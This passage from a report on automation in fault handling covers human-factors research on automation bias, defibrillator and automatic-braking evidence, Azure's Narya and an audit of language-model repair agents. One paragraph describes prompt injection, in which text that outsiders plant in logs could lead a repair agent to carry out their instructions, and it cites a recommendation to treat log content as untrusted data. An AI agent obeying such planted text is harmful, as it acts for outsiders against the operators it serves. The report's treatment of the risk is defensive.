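| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in) | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows support the lumberjack effect. The evidence in the other two is weaker, because the drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance and the drop in situation awareness was only just significant. Situation awareness improved with more automation in two of the eleven experiments that measured it.

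Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. An average of −0.34 could mean that people took a second longer to recover from a failure, or ten minutes longer. A company can't use these figures to work out how much worse a failure would be with an extra degree of automation.

The researchers then separately analysed six experiments comparing software that analyses a situation with software that also selects the action. In these experiments, the benefit in normal operation was more consistent (+0.68), and so was the harm after a failure (−0.90). They concluded that people are better prepared to take over if they choose the actions themselves. On the scale of authority levels, a system starts selecting actions at L1, when it recommends switching to the standby pump, long before anyone lets it switch pumps by itself.

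If this is right, keeping a human in charge of the final decision gives less protection than it seems to. However, the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure how people performed after the automation failed. The participants were also students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how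 the crews dealt with a failure.

An earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), described other simulator studies with similar results. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, although most participants were engineers working alone. In another, software took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched for moments when the operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases out of 144. They had experts examine these cases and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

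Wickens and Onnasch's group had several objections to the 2020 paper. The most important is that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the software itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant didn't close, but the software that guided the crew kept working. Wickens and colleagues point out that working software designed to help people manage faults could well make them better at it.

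They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. It asked operators how important different readings were, which an experienced operator might know without knowing what the readings currently showed. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect, and it didn't measure routine performance at all. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, because they reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning could partly defend the awareness measure, since it had picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

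The objection about what failed seems to settle the narrow question. If the pump's bearing wears out and the software correctly guides an engineer through the switch to the standby pump, the nuclear results are relevant, and they suggest that more automation does no harm and may help. But if the software wrongly diagnoses a worn bearing when a pipe is blocked, the engineer has to notice the mistake. The nuclear experiment didn't test whether crews can do that.

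Jamieson and Skraaning are right that evidence from students is a poor basis for designing a control room, and their critics agree that studies of complex control tasks are badly needed. Balfe and colleagues studied one such task in *Impact of Automation* and found that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, and that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions.

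In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce from data on one how people will perform in the other. This is too strong, because skills fade in complex plants too. They also found a practical problem when they tried to assign a level of automation to six realistic plant scenarios. They could justify almost any classification, depending on which devices they counted and how. A scale like L0 to L4 is easier to apply to a single repair than to a whole plant, where dozens of automatic devices work at different levels at once.

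### How reliable a warning aid must be

The first question about software that only gives warnings is whether people do better with it than without it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies and compared the benefit of each aid with its reliability, meaning the share of all its judgements that were correct. The break-even point was a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation between results.

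Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, say that an aid is worse than nothing if its reliability is below around 75%, and that people may go on depending on it even then. People can also make too little use of a good aid. In the experiment described in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had help from a fairly accurate aid that also gave its degree of certainty, but they combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of humans worked together.

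The 70% figure is of little use for rare faults. The detector in the 10,000-machine example classified 99% of the machines correctly, although only 8% of its warnings were correct (its precision). A detector that never gave a warning would classify 99.9% of them correctly. Faults are far more common in most laboratory tasks, so buyers should ask for a detector's precision and the share of faults it catches at the fault rate of their own machines.

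### False alarms and missed faults

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compares the effects of aids that are equally reliable but make opposite mistakes. In the experiment, 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it went out of range in 40 of the 80 test trials.

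One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The participants knew which kind of mistake to expect. The last column of the table shows how well they could tell failures from normal readings, on a standard measure where higher is better.

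| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The aid with false alarms impaired performance the most. Participants who had it took more than twice as long to report a failure as those with no aid, probably because they checked the gauge after each alarm. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. The aid's precision was 56%, seven times that of the detector in the 10,000-machine example.

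The false alarms also made participants less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. The aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even in trials with no alarm and no failure, they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights and similarly found that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

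Misses did less harm. Participants whose aid sometimes failed to sound the alarm watched the gauge more closely, which made their steering worse. But they still trusted the alarm when it sounded and responded as quickly as the group with the perfect aid.

Each group had about eight students, and not every experiment has produced the same result. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a 75% reliable aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of both. One possible explanation is that a false alarm does little harm if the pilot can quickly see that it is false, whereas the gauge in the other experiment required mental arithmetic.

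In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) with a simulated chemical plant, participants ignored many alarms when most were false and there was no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check an alarm against the underlying data, even if checking took more effort. But they started ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. This suggests that it would help to show an engineer a pump's raw vibration readings next to the alarm, as long as she has time to look at them.

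### Following wrong advice from AI

An alarm only draws attention to a problem, but many AI systems also propose an answer. Several recent experiments have measured automation bias by asking people for a judgement, showing them the AI's answer and then letting them change their minds.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experiment classified each estimate as above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, an automation-bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but the experts' estimates appeared to be further off when they were in a hurry. The comparison used only descriptive statistics, so it is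 weaker evidence than the 7% rate.

Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians who used an earlier generation of computerised diagnostic software dropped their own correct decisions for its wrong advice in 6% of cases, and the rate hasn't changed much since.

The rate of 6% or 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. An expert can drop a correct answer for a wrong one only if she was right to begin with and the AI was wrong. If that was true of 100 of the 560 assessments, for example, then the experts switched to the wrong answer in 38% of the cases where their independent judgement was needed. This second rate is the relevant one for a company that relies on human approval to catch bad repairs.

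*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants identified something, received advice and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The difference may come from the cadets' military training or from how the academy selects them.

Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The off-switch analysis predicts a similar imbalance for an operator who knows that the harm from a bad repair exceeds the benefit of a good one. But people may also reject good advice because they distrust AI or prefer their own first answer. In a plant, engineers with the same tendency would block useful repairs more often than they approved harmful ones. This is safer if the machine can wait, but worse if it is about to fail.

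Motivation and expertise seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none. The survey suggests that online workers had little incentive to check the advice, but they also knew less about the subject, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of expertise.

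Research on remedies is less direct. Extra effort discouraged corrections in the experiment with 2,784 participants, so the obvious remedy is to make rejecting a repair as quick as approving it. A system that requires a written reason for rejecting a repair should also require one for approving it. In the same experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI made fewer corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the experiment, adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

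Asking operators for their own diagnosis before they see the software's might also help, because it makes them look at the evidence. But the pathologists and the cadets had already committed to an answer, and some still gave up a correct one. Asking first also takes time that operators may not have during a large incident.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that is impossible, having them practice on a simulator. She advised against making the software fail on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but trainers can teach general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

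### What a laboratory session leaves out

Researchers make faults common in laboratory experiments because they would otherwise have almost nothing to measure. In the joystick experiment, half of the trials contained a failure, and each participant finished in about 50 minutes. If failures had been as rare as in the example of the 10,000 machines, each participant would have needed about 333 hours to see 40 of them. But an operator who hasn't seen a fault for months may not expect one the way participants do when they have just seen ten.

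Experiments that ask for a judgement before showing the advice also miss errors in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a plant, the engineer usually has no reason to examine a pump until the software reports a problem, so if it reports nothing, she may never look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users in aviation and monitoring tasks who overlooked problems in this way, as well as users who acted on the system's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured only errors from following wrong advice and leaves overlooked problems to future research.

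The loss of skill over years of service is even harder to reproduce in an experiment, because students who learned a task an hour ago have no old skills to lose. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Testing this would mean following operators for a large part of their careers.

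The stakes are also lower in experiments than in real operation. The students with the joystick earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, and a mistake turned the screen red. Real consequences might make people more careful, but fear and the risk of blame could also make their decisions worse, and no experiment puts participants in the kind of danger that the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents faced.

Professional operators are hard to recruit for experiments because there are few of them and their time is expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run three large experiments to work out how to use novices in research on control-room tasks while keeping both enough realism and laboratory control. Using professionals doesn't make an experiment fully realistic either, because even licensed crews know when they are in a simulator and have good reason to expect that something will go wrong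 before the session ends.

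## Trials and field data on products that act on their own warnings

Faults are rarer in real products than in laboratory experiments, and mistakes have more serious consequences, so product records are better evidence of whether software should act on its own warnings. Implanted defibrillators, cars with automatic brakes and Microsoft's cloud servers all act without human approval. By contrast, the F-35 fighter's fault-reporting system identifies faults but leaves the repairs to mechanics.

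### Defibrillators that wait before they treat

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat of someone at risk of sudden cardiac death. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for longer than a set time, the device responds with pacing (a burst of small electrical pulses that can break the fast rhythm) or a shock. A doctor chooses the settings in advance and nobody approves the individual treatments, so the device is at L4. Asking the patient for approval would often be pointless, because they may already have fainted.

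Implantable defibrillators reduce deaths from all causes, mostly by preventing sudden cardiac death, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. But they can mistake a fast heartbeat that starts in the upper chambers of the heart for one that starts in the lower chambers, which is usually much more dangerous. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of needless shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Needless shocks were also associated with twice the risk of death. The patients who had these rhythms may have been sicker to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the shocks killed anyone.

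For years doctors set implantable defibrillators to act early. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought only rapid treatment could stop a patient from getting worse, so they accepted more needless shocks. They kept the repair threshold low because they assumed that the loss from treating late was so large that even a weak warning justified treatment.

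The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested this assumption. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients, all of whom had received their device as a precaution, to three groups. In the conventional group, the devices treated heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more. In the high-rate group, they treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. In the delayed group, they waited 60 seconds before treating rates from 170 to 199, and 12 seconds before treating rates from 200 to 249.

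Both changes appeared to help. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that needless treatment in the high-rate group occurred at 21% of the rate in the conventional group, and deaths at 45%. Both groups had the same kind of hardware, and the difference in results came from the number a doctor entered into it.

The new settings also reduced "appropriate" treatments, in which the device had correctly identified a fast rhythm from the lower chambers. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) reports no increase in harm, and suggests that many of the slower rhythms stop by themselves. A device can therefore identify a rhythm correctly and still treat it needlessly. Conventional devices were unlikely to reveal this, because they treated such rhythms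 before anyone could see whether they would stop. Holding out some of the 109 flagged machines from intervention would similarly show whether they would have failed without it.

The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in needless treatment. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating" and asked for further study. It raised the possibility that pacing itself does harm, although doctors had worried mainly about shocks. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues looked again at the same patients in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the cause of the fall in deaths was still unclear. The trial also provides little evidence about people who have already survived a dangerous rhythm, for whom a fast heartbeat is more likely to be a real emergency. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

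Other studies support the main result about needless treatment. In the ADVANCE III trial, one group's devices acted after 18 fast beats out of 24, and the other's after 30 out of 40. At 200 beats per minute, the first takes at least 5.4 seconds and the second at least 9. The longer wait reduced needless shocks without making patients faint more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rates above 220. Each year about 3.5% of them had an appropriate treatment and 2% a needless one, and no deaths were attributed to the settings. Because the registry had no control group, it can't show that a threshold of 220 is better than 200.

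Sensing a second chamber of the heart can also help prevent needless shocks, as a higher threshold does. Some devices sense only one chamber, while others also sense an upper chamber and can compare the two. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber* reanalysed the OPTION trial, which included both kinds. Counting only shocks at 200 beats per minute or more, instead of 170 or more, significantly reduced the share of patients with needless shocks among those with single-chamber devices, but made no difference among those with dual-chamber devices.

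This seems to contradict MADIT-RIT, which found a large benefit without including any single-chamber devices. The likely explanation is that OPTION's analysis counted shocks, whereas much of the needless treatment in MADIT-RIT was pacing at heart rates between 170 and 200 beats per minute. If so, the second sensor prevented needless shocks, the more serious error, but doctors still needed a better threshold to prevent needless pacing.

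Practice changed after the trial. In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to have defibrillators wait until detection was certain, even though the devices would then miss some important rhythms. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* describes the change in Japan. Devices there used to begin pacing when the heart rate reached 150 or 170 beats per minute. The later recommendation was to set the threshold at 170 and have the device either wait 60 seconds before acting or only record the rhythm. With modern settings, about 7% of patients receive a needless shock within four years.

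But a new recommendation doesn't change the settings of a device that is already in someone's chest. Many more people have older devices than receive new ones each year, and somebody at a clinic has to reprogram each older device. Until then, the old threshold keeps causing needless treatments that doctors now know how to prevent.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a phone app that would let patients help decide whether the device delivers therapy. A patient with a fast heartbeat who feels well has information the device lacks, and under the off-switch analysis this is when the device should ask. The app is only a concept so far. If a patient didn't answer, the device would have to treat that as consent, because the patient may have fainted, even though they may only have left the phone in another room.

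### Cars that warn and cars that brake

A driver can respond to a warning, but needs time to do it. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 6 \text{ metres}$$

If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 15 metres before braking begins. A warning therefore has to come at least 21 metres from the obstacle, while automatic brakes can wait until about 6 metres (slightly more in practice, because brakes don't reach full force at once). Over those 15 metres, the software can detect whether the driver is already braking, or whether the obstacle is a parked car beside a bend. So a system that acts can wait for more evidence than one that only warns.

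The largest body of evidence on such systems comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines data on 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The table shows the estimated reduction in the type of crash each system is meant to prevent, with 95% confidence intervals.

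| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lane warning only | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
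| Lane warning and corrective steering | Leaving the road | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) |
| Lane warning, corrective steering and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) |

Automatic braking is one of the best arguments for letting software act alone. It reduced fatal and serious front-to-rear crashes by 41.8%. It has also improved, reducing crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in cars from 2021 to 2023.

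However, the study doesn't separate the effect of automatic braking from that of the warning. Every car with automatic brakes also had a collision warning, and PARTS had too few newer cars with only the warning to study them separately. Some of the 49.1% must come from drivers who heard the warning and braked in time.

The lane systems allow a more direct comparison of warning with acting. Warning plus steering had a statistically significant effect and warning alone did not, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the steering may add little or nothing. The PARTS data also show only which systems a car was built with, not whether they were on at the time of the crash. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the others, so the benefit to those who leave them on could be larger than the measured effect.

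The low figures for pedestrians and lanes also show that automatic action doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Stopping behind a car in the same lane is probably easier than detecting a person who steps off the pavement at night.

The study cannot show how often cars brake unnecessarily. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models. The data come from police crash reports, so a car that brakes hard on an empty road without crashing does not appear in them. Unnecessary braking in traffic may make the data misleading because of how PARTS estimates the benefit.

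PARTS doesn't know how many miles each car drove. It compares the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead ($A$) with the number that another vehicle hit from behind ($B$), because a car that spends more time on the road should have more of both. Leaving out adjustments for things like the driver's age and the weather, the estimate is

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{with}}/B_{\text{with}}}{A_{\text{without}}/B_{\text{without}}}$$

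The 49.1% estimate assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect how often a car gets hit from behind. But phantom braking would make those crashes more common, which would increase $B_{\text{with}}$ and make the system look better than it is. If automatic braking made cars 5% more likely to be hit from behind, for example, the true reduction would be about 46.6%.

This doesn't overturn the result. Automatic braking would have to nearly double the number of cars hit from behind to account for the whole 49.1%, and PARTS cites earlier comparisons, based on miles driven, that support its method. But the study can't show how much harm needless braking does. Measuring that would require the cars' own records of every time they braked, including when nothing happened.

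### Servers that move their customers before they fail

Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Several share one physical computer, so if it crashes, they all go down. In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) describe Narya, a system that tries to prevent these outages by acting before the crash.

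In one example, software predicted that a computer running 16 virtual machines had a 70% chance of failing, but nobody acted on the prediction. Customers kept using the computer, and it received a seventeenth virtual machine. It crashed about 31 hours later. The control software spent over an hour testing the computer and trying to restart it before rebuilding the virtual machines elsewhere. A later diagnosis found a suspected disk fault.

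Narya looks for trouble with 51 rules written by engineers, such as two internal processor errors within 30 days, and with a machine-learning model that predicts failures up to seven days ahead. It then has several options:

- do nothing
- put new customers on the computer only if there is no better place
- put no new customers on it at all
- move running virtual machines to another computer, with hardly any interruption
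- restart the underlying software while keeping the virtual machines' state
- disconnect the virtual machines, start them elsewhere and send the computer for repair

Before Narya, Azure applied a fixed sequence of steps to every suspect computer. Narya instead tries different actions on randomly chosen computers and counts how many customers' machines are interrupted over the following 10 to 30 days. Some of these tests include doing nothing as an option, which gives Microsoft the untreated cases for comparison that most automatic repair systems lack. In many of the tests, the software gradually shifts towards whichever action seems to work best, but keeps trying the others on 5% or 10% of the computers in case conditions change.

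In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it targeted by an estimated 26% compared with the old strategy. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced them by about 35%. Because the old strategy was also automatic, the 26% reflects the benefit of choosing actions by experiment and doesn't compare automation with human decisions.

Comparing a system with a fixed strategy can also exaggerate the system's benefits. In July 2020, a firmware update caused one rule to flag many more healthy computers. The old strategy would have handled these badly, so Narya's apparent savings jumped. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure, reasoning that engineers would have noticed the problem and fixed the old strategy by hand.

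Narya's warnings have a precision of 79.5%, far above the 8% of the detector in the 10,000-machine example, but it predicts only 50.7% of the failures that its rules and model are meant to catch. The paper's "false positive rate" of 20.5% is the share of warnings that were wrong, not the share of healthy computers that were flagged. A warning also counts as correct if Narya dealt with the computer before it failed and a later diagnosis confirmed the fault, though some of those computers might have run for months longer.

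The individual tests are more informative than the overall figure, because several of them contradicted what the engineers expected.

An accurate prediction didn't always allow an effective response. Of the computers that reported a certain disk-controller error, 85% had failed within seven days. In the test, moving customers off these computers made little difference at first, because many failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged for the move to work. A benefit took months to show, mostly because Narya had kept new customers off the computers. The engineers then tried restarting the underlying software on 51 such computers, and it didn't work on any of them.

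For another type of error, a gentler response worked better. Azure used to block new customers from the computer for a week, move the existing customers it could, then force the rest off and send the computer for repair. It switched to returning the computer to normal use if it hadn't failed by the end of the week. Interruptions from that type of error then fell by about half, because much of the harm had come from the repair.

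For one type of timeout, doing nothing seemed slightly better than acting until late March 2020, when acting became consistently better. Narya switched to acting, but Levy and colleagues don't know what had changed in Azure. An engineer who had ended the test in February and chosen to do nothing would have kept doing so after it became the worse option.

Even at Azure's scale, the tests that produced a winner took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of about a month, and two others produced none. A factory with only four hundred pumps would wait far longer for a result.

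Narya also depends on people. Outdated rules sometimes flagged many computers in a short time, so engineers limited the rate of actions and built a separate alarm for such cases. They also started to monitor customers' support tickets, because counting interruptions missed some of the harm. Narya's monitoring once caught a format change in several important signals that had broken part of its input. Levy and colleagues could have fully automated the system but kept engineers involved to catch harm that the software does not measure.

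Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that only a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and side effects can establish that a system improves outcomes. The evidence for Narya comes close to that standard. None of the language-model systems they audited had such evidence for the changes it made.

In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe a newer system that builds on Narya and has run since 2024. They credit it with a further reduction in reboots of over 36% but don't describe the comparison behind the figure, so it is much weaker evidence than Narya's tests. When the new system can't move a virtual machine by itself, it warns the customer and sets a deadline for moving it. The customer gets up to seven days' notice, so the warning can still be useful, which is rarely true of warnings in a car.

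### A fighter jet that reports its own faults

A presentation hosted by the PHM Society (2009) lists the designers' ambitious aims for fault reporting on the F-35. These include flying more missions, reducing costs, making an aircraft with one engine as reliable as one with two, and "Eliminate False Alarms". The designers also wanted to end two familiar maintenance problems: faults that mechanics cannot reproduce, and parts that pass every workshop test after mechanics remove them.

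Sensors on the aircraft record signs of trouble. After a flight, ground servers process the data to identify faults and track how much life important parts have left, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The servers belong to ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system, which also handles maintenance and spare parts. The software may diagnose a fault, but a mechanic still has to replace the part.

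False alarms were a problem for the system. *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*, a highly critical article in The National Interest, says that DOT&E credited a software patch with helping to filter them. It also says that ALIS had gone through at least 27 versions and still caused more problems than it solved. Such a filter works like a higher threshold, so it may also hide real faults. Checking for this requires comparing the suppressed alarms with what mechanics later find on the aircraft.

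Readiness figures can't substitute for this. In its report for 2019, DOT&E found that the F-35B and F-35C were missing their interim goals for reliability and ease of maintenance, and that the F-35A had passed 75,000 flight hours without meeting the final requirements due at that point. These totals don't show whether the jets fell short because parts broke, spares arrived late, or mechanics spent their time on false alarms.

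Better manufacturing could make the alarms less trustworthy. The 2024 DOT&E report cites programme data showing that the number of production defects discovered only after a jet had left the factory fell by 63% between 2016 and 2023, although some are still found this way. If real faults in the 10,000-machine example became 63% rarer and the detector stayed the same, its precision would drop from 8% to about 3%. Engineers who improve a product may therefore also have to adjust its alarms.

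One advantage of leaving the repair to mechanics is that when the workshop finds nothing wrong with a part, the maintenance crew learns that the alarm was probably false. But this is an expensive way to learn, and it works only if somebody reports the workshop's findings to the people who set the thresholds.

### When acting beats warning

None of these studies compares software that acts on a warning with a person who receives the same warning at the same moment and decides what to do. The defibrillator trials and most of Narya's tests compare one automatic setting with another. PARTS compares cars that warn the driver and brake automatically with cars that don't brake automatically. The case for letting products act rather than only warn therefore depends partly on reasoning about whether a person could respond in time.

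That reasoning is strong when a person can't respond before the harm occurs. Someone who has fainted can't approve a shock, and a driver who gets half a second's notice can't brake in time. The reasoning is much weaker for a suspect server with two days left, where automation is justified only if it makes better decisions or saves labour. Narya's results suggest that it can, provided that somebody keeps testing the decisions.

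Software that can respond in a fraction of a second can use more of the available time to collect evidence before it acts. Doctors had instead used the speed of defibrillators to treat patients sooner, and MADIT-RIT suggests that they should have set the devices to wait longer.

The threshold matters a great deal when the evidence is crude and a needless action does harm, as with a single-chamber defibrillator that relies mainly on heart rate. It matters less when the system has a second sensor or when the action is nearly harmless, such as moving a virtual machine. Narya's gentler response to one error halved the interruptions without any change to the warning. How much the threshold matters in cars is still unknown, because PARTS pools many manufacturers' systems and can't separate the effects of their different settings.

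For years, doctors set defibrillators to act early, in good faith. Each treated patient looked like a success, so doctors could not have learned from any individual patient's record that waiting was better. They learned it only because a trial randomly assigned some patients to devices set to wait longer before acting.

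## Tests of AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems

Narya, Azure's system for handling failing servers, could choose only from a short list of actions engineers had given it. A language-model agent can read logs in a format it has never seen, decide what to look up next and, with the right permissions, run the same commands as an engineer. It can therefore attempt many more kinds of repair, but its behaviour is harder to predict and test.

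### How an agent works through an incident

Zhao and colleagues trace how a fault spreads when a payment service's new release slowly fills up its memory. The payment program keeps pausing to clear out old data, so it answers slowly. The checkout program then resends its requests, and the extra traffic slows everything down further until an alarm goes off. The alarm reports slow checkouts, which are several steps removed from the release that caused them.

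An agent might start by checking where the slow requests spend their time, and find that they are waiting for the payment service. This has at least three possible explanations: a surge of customers, a slow database, or the new release. The agent should consider all three, record the evidence for and against each, and choose the query that best distinguishes between them. For example, it could compare memory use in copies of the program running the old and new releases. If memory use grows only in copies running the new release, that release is the likely cause.

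The agent then picks a repair, which here should be going back to the old release, not just restarting. Afterwards it should check that checkouts are fast again, the backlog of requests has cleared, and memory has stopped growing. If any check fails, it reconsiders the explanations.

In Zhao and colleagues' formal model, the agent bases each decision on six inputs: its current view of the possible causes, everything it has observed so far, a map of which programs depend on which, stored knowledge such as repair manuals and past incidents, its tools, and its permissions. It can run a query or a test, make a repair, call a human, or stop.

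Each of these inputs can be wrong. A program that records far more data than its neighbours can look more suspicious just because there is more to find. If the agent saves a wrong diagnosis in its memory, it may later treat that diagnosis as evidence, like the software that counted every repair as a confirmed fault. Logs can also contain text written by outsiders. A customer could type an instruction into the name field of an order form, and the agent might obey it when it reads the log. Zhao and colleagues therefore want agents to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data.

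### What 22 systems could do, and how well anyone had tested them

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system separately from its authority level. The grade depends on the strongest reported test of the system.

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | The idea is coherent |
| E1 | A benchmark with constructed or public data, including deliberately injected faults | How accurate the system is compared with others on the same test |
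| E2 | Past incidents from a real company, replayed offline | How it does on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or a user study | People use it |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in live operation that measures recovery and harm | Whether it improves outcomes |

A grade applies only to the part that was tested. Engineers used the data collector of one audited system, RCACopilot, in live operation, but its language model's diagnoses still needed separate evidence. Without this rule, a company could deploy a harmless component and claim that the whole system had been proven in practice.

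The audit covers 22 language-model systems. Fourteen only give advice (L1), and six run their own queries but can't change anything (L2). None works at L3, where a person approves each repair. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, carry out repairs on their own within set limits (L4). Twelve of the 22 have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation, and none has E4 evidence. The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature was for Narya, which doesn't use a language model.

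Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to engineers. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The study didn't analyse what happens when a repair has to be undone.

STRATUS has separate agents for investigation and repair, and it can undo a repair that makes things worse. Its designers argue that it therefore won't leave a system worse than it found it, as long as nobody else changes the system at the same time, every undo works, and the risk of each action is bounded. The first condition would be hard to meet in a large outage, when several engineers may be trying fixes at once. The only evidence for STRATUS comes from benchmarks (E1).

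The evidence is weaker for systems with more authority, partly because they are riskier to test. Diagnosing a replayed incident is harmless even if the agent is wrong, but a bad repair in live operation can cause an outage. Zhao and colleagues suggest first replaying old incidents, then letting the agent investigate live ones without permission to change anything, and finally allowing narrow, reversible repairs on a small part of the system.

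The audit by Zhao and colleagues found very little published evidence for letting language-model agents make repairs unsupervised. It covered only published work with an evaluation and left out marketing claims, so a company could be running a powerful agent that nobody has written a paper about.

### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

Benchmarks can test repairs without endangering a real service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems on live copies of practice applications, such as a hotel-booking site. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. For each problem, the agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

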